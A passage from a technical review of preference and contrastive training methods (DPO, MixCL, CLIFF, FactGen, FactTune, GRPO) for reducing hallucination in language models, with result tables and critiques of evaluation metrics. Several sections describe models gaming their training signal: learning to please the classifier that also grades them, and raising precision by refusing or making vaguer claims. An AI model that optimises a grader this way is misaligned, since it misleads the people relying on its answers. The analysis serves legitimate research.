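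PHANTOM, a collection of questions about company filings with the US securities regulator, has the same length problem as HaluEval. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote both the true and the false answers, so a difference in authorship can't be the reason. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 15,443 pairs and found that the false answers averaged 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. The shortest false answer had 28 words, while the median true answer had 25, so at least half of the true answers were shorter than every false one. The true answers also shared more three-word sequences with the filings. A model could therefore learn to quote, which helps only when it has a document to quote from.

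The same researchers generated nine kinds of errors and tested a detector based on a language model on them. The detector missed answers that were far from the correct one more often than it missed subtle edits, so a small edit is not necessarily a hard negative.

### The model's own answers

In an on-policy pair, the model being trained wrote both texts, so they don't differ in authorship, and the errors are ones the model actually makes. Li and colleagues also collected natural errors by having people label 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers, 977 of which contained hallucinations. Those 977 answers have no true counterparts, but sampling the same prompt several times can produce both true and false answers.

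True and false texts can still differ in length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) sampled answers from a Llama and a Mistral model on three sets of questions and found that the wrong answers tended to be longer. Length alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. That is far below HaluEval's 0.970, but enough for a model to learn the difference during training. The paper suggests that wrong answers are longer because a model adds context to keep them coherent and because one error leads to others.

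Sampling also fails on questions where the model always gives the same answer. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital every time, a developer has no true answer to pair with the false one and must get it from another source. Mixing sources brings back the difference in style between true and false texts. Mask-DPO compared pairs from different sources as part of its tests on new topics.

### TrueBrief, a full recipe

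*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from JPMorgan Chase, combined swaps with prompted errors. The aim was to make small models summarize news articles more faithfully, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Their method starts from a reference summary, which becomes the preferred text. A program extracts the named entities, such as people, places and dates. A language model is given the list and generates a similar but different value for each, and the program puts these values into the summary. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrites one or more sentences, using a prompt that includes an instruction to preserve the meaning and an invitation to add relevant details. The model is given only the sentence, so any details it adds have no basis in the article. The Leeds summary might become "The factory in Bradford will cut 300 jobs in April as part of a wider plan to reduce costs."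 This altered summary is the rejected text, and DPO trains a model on the pair.

How heavily the summaries were corrupted seemed to matter. Lakara and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of a summary's statements that the article supports, with GPT-4o as judge. On the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning on the true summaries alone scored 0.73, DPO with only swaps scored 0.71, and DPO with swaps plus one rewritten sentence scored 0.77. When Llama rewrote at least half of the sentences, the score fell back to 0.71. The researchers attribute this drop to heavy rewriting changing the style, so that the model learns to imitate the style of the preferred summaries instead of their faithfulness. Swaps alone may have scored low because small models' own mistakes are more often additions than wrong names.

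They also tested whether three rejected summaries are better than one. For each article, they made three versions of the summary, with one, half or all of the sentences rewritten. Unlike some other developers, they did not rank these versions against each other or present them in order of difficulty. One variant of DPO averaged over the three in the loss. Another compared the preferred summary with all three at once, much as InfoNCE does with its negatives. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

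| Parameters | Untrained | True summaries only | DPO, one rejected | Three rejected, averaged | Three rejected, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | – |

A third variant, tested only on the smallest model, put each of the three rejected summaries in its own pair and scored 0.74. At 3 billion parameters, using one rejected summary only ties with the averaged version and with training on true summaries alone, although Lakara and colleagues conclude that it always works best.

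The differences are small elsewhere too. DPO's score on the smallest model has a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as its lead over training on true summaries. The paper's fuller version of these results gives 0.74 and 0.75 for the first two entries in the top row, which would halve that lead. The table does suggest that negatives add little when a model is already faithful. The gain on the smallest model did not come from leaving out content, since GPT-4o rated the DPO summaries as slightly more complete.

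This recipe also gives the model a cue for telling the two texts apart, because the preferred text is a reference summary, while the rejected one contains parts that Llama wrote and embellished. A model that learns to avoid Llama's embellishments would do well on this task, since much of writing a faithful summary is leaving out unsupported details. Learning this would help it less with a question like what the capital of Australia is, where the wrong answer is no more embellished than the right one.

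### True texts with unfamiliar facts

Training on the preferred text can teach a model to make up facts even if the text is entirely true. A biography of the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer might mention that he became a professor at Halle. If the pretraining data contained almost nothing about Raumer, the model's weights don't favour Halle over any other university. Training on the sentence still makes the model more likely to produce it. The model may then learn to name a university for every obscure professor, and many of those names will be wrong.

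Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on short questions and varied the share whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and hallucinated more as it learned them. *FLAME* (2024) applied the same idea to the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It identified human-written answers with content unfamiliar to the model as one cause of hallucination. For questions about facts, it therefore replaced the human answers with the model's own.

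Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, extended the question to long answers. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters on texts from Wikipedia and on the models' own answers, sampled ten times per prompt. They split each text into individual claims, filtered the claims, and had another model merge the remaining ones into a paragraph. If no claims remained, they used a refusal as the training text.

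Newman and colleagues compared two filters. MiniCheck, an automatic checker, kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it. The other filter, a probe, used the model's internal activations to predict whether a claim was supported. They treat the probe's prediction as the model's own belief, although they trained the probe on MiniCheck's labels for a separate set of people, films or medical terms. They kept the number of claims in the training texts the same across conditions, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

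The three domains were biographies (7,207 training subjects), plots of books and films (2,257), and medical terms (500). The table shows factual precision, in per cent, on subjects the models had not trained on. For the "random" column, the researchers picked claims from the model's own answers without regard to whether they were true.

| Domain and model | Untrained | Wikipedia | Own text, random | Own text, MiniCheck | Own text, probe |
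|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
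| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Training on Wikipedia text made two of the models less accurate on plots than they were without training. Even training on randomly chosen claims from a model's own answers gave better results than Wikipedia text in six of the nine rows. The probe gave the best result in every row, beating MiniCheck by 0.1 to 7.9 points, although 14% to 37% of the claims the probe accepted lacked support in Wikipedia.

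Newman and colleagues also applied the probe to the Wikipedia texts, and the results are the strongest evidence that unfamiliar facts are to blame. They assumed that all claims in those texts were true, so filtering could only remove true claims. Precision still rose by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, Llama 2 on biographies, the probe rejected every claim and left nothing to train on.

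Part of this improvement comes from the model making fewer and vaguer claims. Mistral's biographies averaged 63.1 claims before training and 10.5 after. Multiplying by the precision gives about 19 supported claims per biography before training and 8 after. The model also declined to answer 29.3% of the time, up from 1.2%. The claims that only the probe accepted tended to be vague, such as "His mother remarried" in a biography of George Washington, whereas only MiniCheck accepted the claim about his place of birth.

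Some of the improvement carried over to other domains. Mistral reached 68.6% on biographies after training on plots with the probe filter, though it declined 44.5% of the prompts. Llama 2 scored 46.4% on plots after training on medical terms, compared with 47.4% untrained. On TriviaQA, a set of short questions, the probe did slightly worse than MiniCheck. Training on the reference answers cut Mistral's precision there from 68.3% to 44.2%.

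Newman and colleagues trained on single texts without negatives, so we can only infer what their results mean for contrastive pairs. Objectives that raise the probability of the preferred text, especially those with an added likelihood term, could encourage the same guesswork if that text is full of facts unfamiliar to the model. On-policy pairs should be safer because the model was already fairly likely to write the preferred text. The danger should also be smaller in summarization, where the model can copy a fact like "200 jobs" from the article even if its training data never mentioned the factory.

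The choice of negative text also affects what the model learns. When both biographies of Raumer name a university but only one is right, the loss doesn't reward the model simply for naming a university. But if a developer pairs a detailed Wikipedia biography with a vague one from the model, the loss rewards detail, and the model may learn to invent it.

### Wrong labels

If a checker marks a true claim false, a true text can end up on the rejected side of a pair, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023), researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer word for word. When a model was asked what Hercules had to take from the Amazon queen Hippolyte, it replied that it was her girdle. The rule marked this reply false because the reference answer was "Magical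 Girdle". But when the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, the rule was right about 98 of them.

Checkers make more mistakes on long answers. On about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies, MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%. Suppose that each text is a single claim, that half of the claims are true, and that the checker errs at random on 16.9% of them, which is MiniCheck's error rate. If each pair consists of an accepted claim and a rejected one, 69% of pairs will prefer a true claim to a false one, and 3% will prefer a false claim to a true one. In the remaining 28%, both claims are true or both are false, so the model learns something unrelated to truth from them.

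Reversed pairs have a disproportionate influence on training because DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model orders against their labels. When the push in the Canberra example has dropped to one sixth, a pair with reversed labels would get a push of five sixths. Under the ranking loss, pairs in the right order eventually stop counting, so the remaining updates come from the reversed ones.

A real checker's errors also follow patterns. The true claims that MiniCheck wrongly rejected tended to be vague or to require some reasoning from the article. Others were missing from Wikipedia. If a checker keeps rejecting the same sort of true claim, adding more pairs won't cancel the error, and the model will learn to avoid such claims. MiniCheck also supplied the final scores in the study by Newman and colleagues, so avoiding these claims could even look like an improvement.

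Texts that a model was prompted to make false can be mislabeled even when no checker assigns the labels, because the model may fail to insert the error. Chen, Zhu and Wang used a second pass to verify the errors they had requested, and it confirmed between 66.3% and 100% of them, depending on the kind of error. The unconfirmed answers may have been true, or wrong in some other way.

HaluEval's prompts carry a similar risk. One of the four kinds of error they describe is an answer that is too general, but such an answer can be true, as "a city in Australia" is for the question about the capital. HaluEval also had ChatGPT choose the "best and correct answer" from two candidates, so this step would tend to keep a supposedly false answer that happened to be right.

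## Did it reduce errors in summaries and dialogue?

The first experiments with contrastive training on facts appeared between 2021 and 2023. Human evaluators usually found fewer errors in the trained models' texts than in those of ordinary models, though the gains were modest. The automatic scores are harder to interpret because some measure word overlap with a reference text and others come from the same program that ranked the training texts. Most of the experiments used BART, whose larger version has about 400 million parameters. Current chatbots use far larger models, so the gains may not be the same size for them.

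### News summaries

Shuyang Cao and Lu Wang, who developed *CLIFF*, began by having two annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries from BART and from PEGASUS, a newer summarization model. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, a collection of BBC reports with one-sentence summaries. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained at least one detail that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported.

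BART had often given these details a low probability. In a summary about a football match, the first token of the wrong opponent, Manchester City, had a probability of only 0.10. The first name of the captain, Wayne Rooney, had a probability of 0.92, although BART could not have got it from the article either.

Cao and Wang made negatives in four ways, which they illustrate with a reference summary about a starving owl found in Flintshire. The first replaces Flintshire with another place from the article, such as Bettisfield. The second blanks out the place and has BART fill the gap without seeing the article. In the example, BART put the owl in a field in South Yorkshire. In the third, a summarization model reads the article and the start of the reference summary, then writes its own ending. For the fourth, Cao and Wang collected whole summaries that BART had written for the training articles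 and kept those in which the first token of a name or number had a probability below 0.21. In one of these, the bird became a golden owl in a Lancashire coal mine.

This last filter was much better at finding errors on XSum, where its F1 score was 74, than on CNN/DailyMail, where it was 40. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the filter flags).

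Cao and Wang trained with representation contrast and the ordinary likelihood loss, weighted equally. The positive examples were the reference summary and a version of it translated into German and back.

Three judges then compared summaries of 100 articles from each collection with those of an ordinary BART model. They accepted a detail if either the article or Wikipedia supported it. The table shows the percentages of summaries they found more accurate and less accurate than BART's; the rest were ties.

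| Method | XSum, more | XSum, less | CNN/DailyMail, more | CNN/DailyMail, less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training, FactCC picks from BART's candidates | 23.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Unlikelihood loss, names filled in by BART | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| Contrast with summaries of other articles | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Contrast with BART's low-probability summaries | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

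The judges saw BART's summary first, with its errors highlighted, but had to find the other models' errors themselves. This probably makes all four methods look better relative to BART than they are, though it doesn't favor any one of them over the others.

The last two rows differ only in their negatives. On XSum, the model did better when it trained against summaries likely to contain errors. On CNN/DailyMail, it did just as well when it trained against summaries that were wrong only because they belonged to other articles. There, the model may have learned to stick to the article without learning what a false detail looks like. The poor filter could also explain the result, if many of the supposedly false CNN/DailyMail summaries were accurate.

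The contrastive models often replaced a wrong name or number with the right one, more often than the models in the first two rows did. But on XSum the judges rated the last-row model's summaries less informative than BART's in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%, so some of the gain may have come with a loss of content.

Cao and Wang's main automatic measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the summary and the article and checks whether each text contains the answers to the other's questions. With the low-probability negatives, BART's score on XSum rose only from 33.09 to 33.35. The unlikelihood loss, applied to the same negatives, lowered it to 32.01, probably because this version of the loss reduced the probability of every word in the rejected summary, even though most words in a faulty summary are correct.

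Cao and Wang also used the annotated summaries to test the measures themselves, by correlating each score with the share of words that belonged to an error. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell in exact proportion to the errors, and 0 would mean that it was useless. QuestEval reached −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE based on shared word order) −0.13 and −0.06, and FactCC −0.02 and −0.13. ROUGE is therefore almost useless for judging whether a summary is accurate, and even QuestEval is a weak guide.

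### Conversation from memory

A summary can be checked against its article, but a conversational model that answers from memory has only the facts stored in its weights, so the aim is factuality rather than faithfulness. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested their method, MixCL, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 conversations on topics such as e-books and toga parties. Each reply in the dataset is labeled with the Wikipedia sentence it should draw on.

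In a pilot study, three experts labelled 200 of BART's replies. They classed 24% as intrinsic hallucinations, which Sun and colleagues define as non-factual statements. Examples include the statements that deer hunting is illegal in the United States and that *Jane Eyre* came out in 1891 (it came out in 1847). The experts classed another 27% as extrinsic hallucinations, meaning irrelevant replies, such as a history of football in response to a question about how many teams are in the NFL. An irrelevant reply can be entirely true, although some in this group were also false, including one that described Leonardo DiCaprio as a classical composer born in Rome in the 15th century. The combined hallucination rate of 51% therefore overstates how often BART's replies were false.

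MixCL gets some of its negatives from a search program, which retrieves Wikipedia passages that resemble the conversation but don't contain the right knowledge. The model generates the others, and a second program discards any that agree with the right knowledge. A true statement about another aspect of the topic could pass this filter and become a negative.

The method then mixes the true and false passages. One true sentence says that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris, and a negative mentions someone born in "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". MixCL replaces "Paris" with the Canadian place, because both are spans of the same type. To target irrelevant replies, it swaps grammatical units such as noun phrases instead of names. The loss for the mixed sentence is

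−Σ [φ log p + (1 − φ) log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of each token given the conversation and the preceding tokens, and φ is 1 for tokens from the true sentence and 0 for tokens from the inserted span. This amounts to likelihood training on the true tokens and unlikelihood training on the false ones.

Marking the whole span as false can penalize a sensible continuation more than the mistake itself. The mistake in the mixed sentence is "Montreal", and "Quebec" is a sensible word to follow it. Suppose the model gives "Montreal" a probability of 0.1, and "Quebec" 0.9 after it. The loss is then 0.105 on "Montreal" and 2.303 on "Quebec", and it pushes the score of "Quebec" down nine times as hard. This problem is probably common, since Cao and Wang found that the later tokens of an error tend to have high probabilities.

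Sun and colleagues trained BART with both this loss and the likelihood loss on replies, and also continued its training on Wikipedia text to limit forgetting. Three annotators then used Google to check 100 replies on topics that appeared in the training conversations and 100 on topics that did not. They scored each reply 1 if factual and 0 if not. KnowBART, in the third row below, looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers.

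| Source of replies | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| MixCL | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| KnowBART | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.95 |

MixCL cut the share of non-factual replies from 24% to 11% on topics seen in training and from 18% to 13% on unseen ones. On seen topics, it matched a system that could look things up. It still made false claims, such as that the Winnipeg Fire Department is one of the largest in the world.

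### What Knowledge-F1 measures

To find out which parts of MixCL mattered, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time. They evaluated these versions with automatic scores such as Knowledge-F1 and did not repeat the human ratings. Knowledge-F1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia sentence it should draw on. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that appear in the sentence) and recall (the share of the sentence's words that appear in the reply).

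If the sentence is "Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris", the false reply "Thierry Henry was born and raised in Montreal" shares seven of its eight words and scores 87.5 out of 100. The true reply "He grew up in France's capital" shares only the word "in" and scores 14.3.

The published results contain a similar mismatch. MSDP, a rival prompting method, had a higher Knowledge-F1 than MixCL on unseen topics (20.3 against 18.0), but annotators found its replies less factual (0.82 against 0.87). Sun and colleagues also praise the use of knowledge in a MixCL reply that says hot yoga has been around since the 5th and 6th centuries BCE. That date applies to yoga in general, but hot yoga was invented in the 20th century.

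With this in mind, the results of removing the parts were as follows.

| Version | Knowledge-F1, seen topics | Knowledge-F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full MixCL | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Random negatives instead of hard ones | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| No contrastive loss | 19.1 | 16.9 |

Removing the contrastive loss lowered scores by 3.2 points on seen topics and 1.1 on unseen ones. Replacing the hard negatives with random ones caused about half of each drop, which supports the idea that a model learns more from errors it could easily make.

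The other half may have little to do with contrast. The mixed sentences are mostly true Wikipedia text about the training topics, and the loss raises the probability of that text. A model trained without the loss isn't trained on this extra text or on the false spans. A fairer comparison would train both models on the same true sentences and only one of them on the false spans.

### Smaller gains on unseen topics

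Both measures improved less on topics that were missing from the training conversations. One would expect this if the model had learned partly facts about the training topics and partly a general habit of avoiding false statements. The extra reading would produce the same pattern, since it covers only those topics.

The human ratings are weak evidence that factuality improved more on seen topics than on unseen ones. BART was already more factual on the unseen topics, which left less room for improvement, and the samples were small. If the replies are independent, each gain has a standard error of about five percentage points. The 13-point gain on seen topics is therefore probably not due to chance, but the five-point gain on unseen topics could be, and so could the eight-point difference between the two gains.

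Lack of room to improve can't explain the Knowledge-F1 results, because the version without the contrastive loss scored lower on unseen topics and still gained less. But a model can raise its Knowledge-F1 score by picking up the wording of Wikipedia articles on the training topics, so the difference might reflect vocabulary rather than factual accuracy. The unseen topics were also a mild test of transfer, since the task, the style of conversation and the source of the facts stayed the same.

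### When the reference is wrong

Overlap scores can reward hallucination when the reference text contains it. The house advertisements that Hashem and colleagues used mention features that are missing from the property records, so a model can match them closely only by inventing details too. On BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference, their contrastive model scored 2.6 and the best earlier system scored 3.6. On FactCC, which compared the text with the record, the contrastive model scored 63.0 and the human-written advertisements scored 48.5.

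Hashem and colleagues also labelled each training text as low, medium or high in hallucination, then asked the model for "low" text when generating. Without the contrastive loss, these labels raised the FactCC score for houses only to 53.0, so most of the gain there came from the contrastive loss. On the texts based on Wikipedia, the labels scored slightly higher than the contrastive loss (82.0 against 81.5).

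The model that combined both techniques still invented a good deal. ChatGPT checked the model's advertisements for 50 houses and found that 67% of the facts in them were supported by the houses' records, and that the advertisements covered 59% of the facts in the records. These figures are rough because ChatGPT made two or three mistakes per house when matching facts between the record and the advertisement.

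ChatGPT's own advertisements also suggest how harmful bad references are. By the same method, 73% of the facts in them were supported when it wrote from the record alone, compared with 65% when it was also given three of the human-written advertisements. FactCC scores for ChatGPT's texts, measured on a larger sample, instead rose from 71.0 to 73.9.

### Training on a checker's ranking

*FactGen* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the ranking loss from BRIO but ordered candidate summaries by faithfulness. A BART model generated 16 candidates for each article, and FactCC ranked them. The paper also added a pretraining stage in which the model reconstructed sentences that followed logically from the rest of a document. The table shows the results on XSum. SummaC, another automatic check, estimates whether the article implies the summary.

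| Model | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 22.5 | 45.9 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| Extra pretraining only | 23.0 | 46.3 | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| Ranking loss only | 41.0 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Both (FactGen) | 37.4 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| CLIFF | 23.5 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 36.4 |

The ranking loss nearly doubled the FactCC score (first column), but this is poor evidence of better summaries. Training also used FactCC to choose the winning summaries, and in Cao and Wang's test, FactCC was the measure with almost no relation to errors on XSum. The score on QuestEval, the best measure in that test, fell slightly. The smaller rise in the SummaC score is more convincing because training did not use SummaC.

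Nyantakyi's (2025) master's thesis, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, has the same problem to a greater degree. It trained GPT-2 with a combination of likelihood, unlikelihood and contrastive losses, but used the same classifier to label the training answers and grade the final ones. The reported rise in accuracy from 0.556 to 0.614 may therefore only mean that the model learned to produce answers the classifier rates as correct, whether or not they are.

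Human judges rated FactGen's summaries of 100 XSum articles more accurate than BART's in 28.5% of cases and less accurate in 12.0%, with no loss of information overall. The judges knew which summaries came from BART, which may have influenced them. One FactGen summary that Lan and colleagues present as faithful is about a man found dead on a road in Alfreton, England. The summary places his body "in a car", but the article mentions a car only in a question about whether anyone had noticed damage to one.

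CLIFF did less well in the same experiment than its developers had reported. Judges rated its summaries more accurate than BART's in 24.5% of cases and less accurate in 17.0%, compared with 31.3% and 7.0% in the original study. Its QuestEval score was below BART's on both news collections. Lan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they had no incentive to make it perform well. CLIFF took 72% of its words from the article, against 70% for BART and 62% for FactGen. Copying more is an easy way to make summaries more faithful, but the difference from BART is too small to explain much of CLIFF's advantage in the judges' ratings.

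FactGen had its clearest success in writing short biographies from tables of facts. Judges found 39.5% of its texts more accurate than BART's and 14.0% less accurate. BART's biography of the scholar Walter William Skeat added that his father was a merchant and that he held a chair in classical philology, neither of which was in the table. FactGen's biography left out both claims, but like BART's it called him a classical scholar, which isn't in the table either.

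In its dialogue test, the model chose among 31 replies, rather than writing one, for a speaker with a known profile, such as someone who owns a German shepherd. One was the real reply, ten agreed with the profile, ten contradicted it and ten were random. BART chose a contradictory reply 40.4% of the time and one that agreed with the profile 30.8% of the time. After the training, the figures were 30.6% and 37.3%. Picking at random would give 32.3% for each, so FactGen had mostly lost BART's bias toward contradictions, but was only slightly better than chance at choosing replies that fit the profile.

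## What does preference training on factual answers achieve?

FactGen uses a checker to rank BART's own summaries against the source article. The same approach works for questions that a model answers from memory, provided the checker can look up the facts elsewhere. Developers then don't have to construct false examples, because the model's own answers supply the errors. A model asked for ten biographies of the same person will usually make different mistakes in each, and the developer only needs to find out which biographies contain fewer mistakes.

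In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with DPO and used no human labels for training. The later DPO experiments described below follow much the same steps as their method, FactTune, which dates from 2023.

### From sampled answers to pairs

Tian and colleagues had Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every response into single claims, and a program then scored the response in one of two ways.

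One score is factual precision, measured with FActScore. A fine-tuned Llama model checks each claim against the Wikipedia article on the person or condition.

The other score uses the model's confidence and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that agree. The largest group's share of the 20 is the confidence for that claim, and the full answer's score is the average confidence over its claims. The method relies on earlier findings that large models are well calibrated, meaning that answers a model gives 70% of the time are right about 70% of the time.

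The two scores can disagree. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt asking for a biography of Marie Curie (both invented, like the confidence values in the table). Answer A is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She died in Paris." Answer B is "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867. She married Pierre Curie in 1895 and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics."

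| Answer | Claim | Wikipedia supports it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Born in Warsaw | yes | 0.90 |
| A | Born in 1867 | yes | 0.80 |
| A | Shared the 1903 physics prize | yes | 0.95 |
| A | Won the 1911 chemistry prize | yes | 0.85 |
| A | Died in Paris | no | 0.50 |
| B | Born in Kraków | no | 0.90 |
| B | Born in 1867 | yes | 0.80 |
| B | Married Pierre Curie | yes | 1.00 |
| B | Married in 1895 | yes | 0.65 |
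| B | Won the 1911 physics prize | no | 0.85 |

A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60 when their claims are checked against Wikipedia, but B scores higher on the model's confidence, 0.84 to 0.80. The claim that Curie was born in Kraków gets the same confidence score as the claim that she was born in Warsaw, because both lead to the question of where she was born, and the score depends only on how consistently the model answers it. Confidence scoring therefore rewards the choice of subject rather than the particular answer. Tian and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the model to bring up subjects it was likely to be right about.

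Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a pair, which gives up to 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 for the 288 people. The model first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, then DPO on the pairs.

### Results on biographies and medical questions

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, and the percentage precision, for 125 people and 100 medical conditions that the models had not trained on. The precision figures differ slightly from what the counts imply, presumably because Tian and colleagues averaged the precision of individual answers.

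| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 69.6 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 60.0 |
| Llama 1, pairs scored by Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81.2 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama 1, pairs scored by confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 81.9 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7 |
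| Llama 2, pairs scored by Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama 2, pairs scored by confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6 |

When the preference pairs were scored against Wikipedia, both models made far fewer errors and more correct claims, so precision can improve without a loss of content. Scoring the pairs by confidence also reduced errors, but the biographies then contained fewer correct claims. Llama 1's biographies were most precise with confidence scoring, but they had a third fewer correct claims than with Wikipedia scoring.

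Llama 1 generated the training answers for both models, so the preference pairs were on-policy only for Llama 1. Llama 2 still improved more, possibly because it already encoded more facts that training could make it more likely to output.

The method reduced errors less in a model that had already been through preference training for helpfulness. In the chat version of Llama 2, training on pairs scored against Wikipedia cut errors per biography from 6.3 to 4.4, but errors per medical answer only from 6.7 to 6.2.

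FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the results, the same weakness as in FactGen. This time there was a small independent check, in which paid participants used Wikipedia to count the errors in 25 answers per model. By their count, the precision of Llama 1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. In medical answers it rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore.

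GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-scored model more fluent than the fine-tuned model in only 33% of 100 comparisons, compared with 75% for the confidence-scored model.

DPO can replace an error with a vaguer, safer statement, as in a biography of the film director Greta Gerwig. Before DPO, Llama 1 wrote that she became interested in film in 2002, when she attended the San Francisco Art Institute. She actually studied at Barnard College in New York. After DPO on Wikipedia-scored pairs, the model wrote that she "started acting at a young age". But it also wrongly wrote that she was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

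### Saying less

Suppose a model writes ten biographies of 20 claims each. Each of the five about famous people has 16 correct claims, and each of the five about obscure people has eight, so 120 of the 200 claims are correct and precision is 60%. The model then learns to refuse to write about the obscure people, while its biographies of the famous people stay the same. FActScore ignores refusals, so precision rises to 80%, although the model has not corrected any claims. If it then cuts each remaining biography to the claim it is most sure of, precision may reach 100%, with five claims in total.

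Refusing to write about the obscure people raises precision by 20 points and removes 40 correct claims and 60 false ones. This is worthwhile if a false claim does at least two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. Cutting the other biographies to one claim each raises precision by another 20 points, but it removes 75 more correct claims and only 20 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false claim does almost four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

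In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced this behaviour using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training and a program assigns each one a reward. In one version of the experiment, an answer earned 1 if a checker found no unsupported sentence in it and 0 otherwise. To measure what the answers left out, they had language models write a checklist for each question, listing the points a useful answer should cover.

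Under this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21% to 41%. The average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the checklist score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The declines were larger for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and whose checklist score fell by more than half.

Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect on Qwen. The model wrote 36 claims per answer, and fewer than 10% of its answers were fully supported. When Wang and colleagues rewarded support, coverage and relevance together, both models improved on support and coverage, though support rose less than under the strict reward. They did not test DPO, but pairs ranked by precision alone create an incentive similar to that of the strict reward.

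### Fixed pairs against online training

Developers usually collect DPO pairs once, before training starts, so the pairs don't include mistakes the model picks up later. Online reinforcement learning samples and scores new answers throughout training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose 3,700 pairs of similar length are described earlier, compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers, each preceded by a written chain of reasoning. They then trained one copy with DPO and another online with GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

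In this experiment, the model wrote four answers to each question. GRPO raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to their distance from the average. With rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.6 and the strengths of the adjustments are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. GRPO still contrasts better and worse answers to the same question, but the answers come from the current model, and the differences in reward determine how large the adjustments are.

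The main reward was

F/(T + 1) + 0.1 × [a judge prefers the answer to the original model's]

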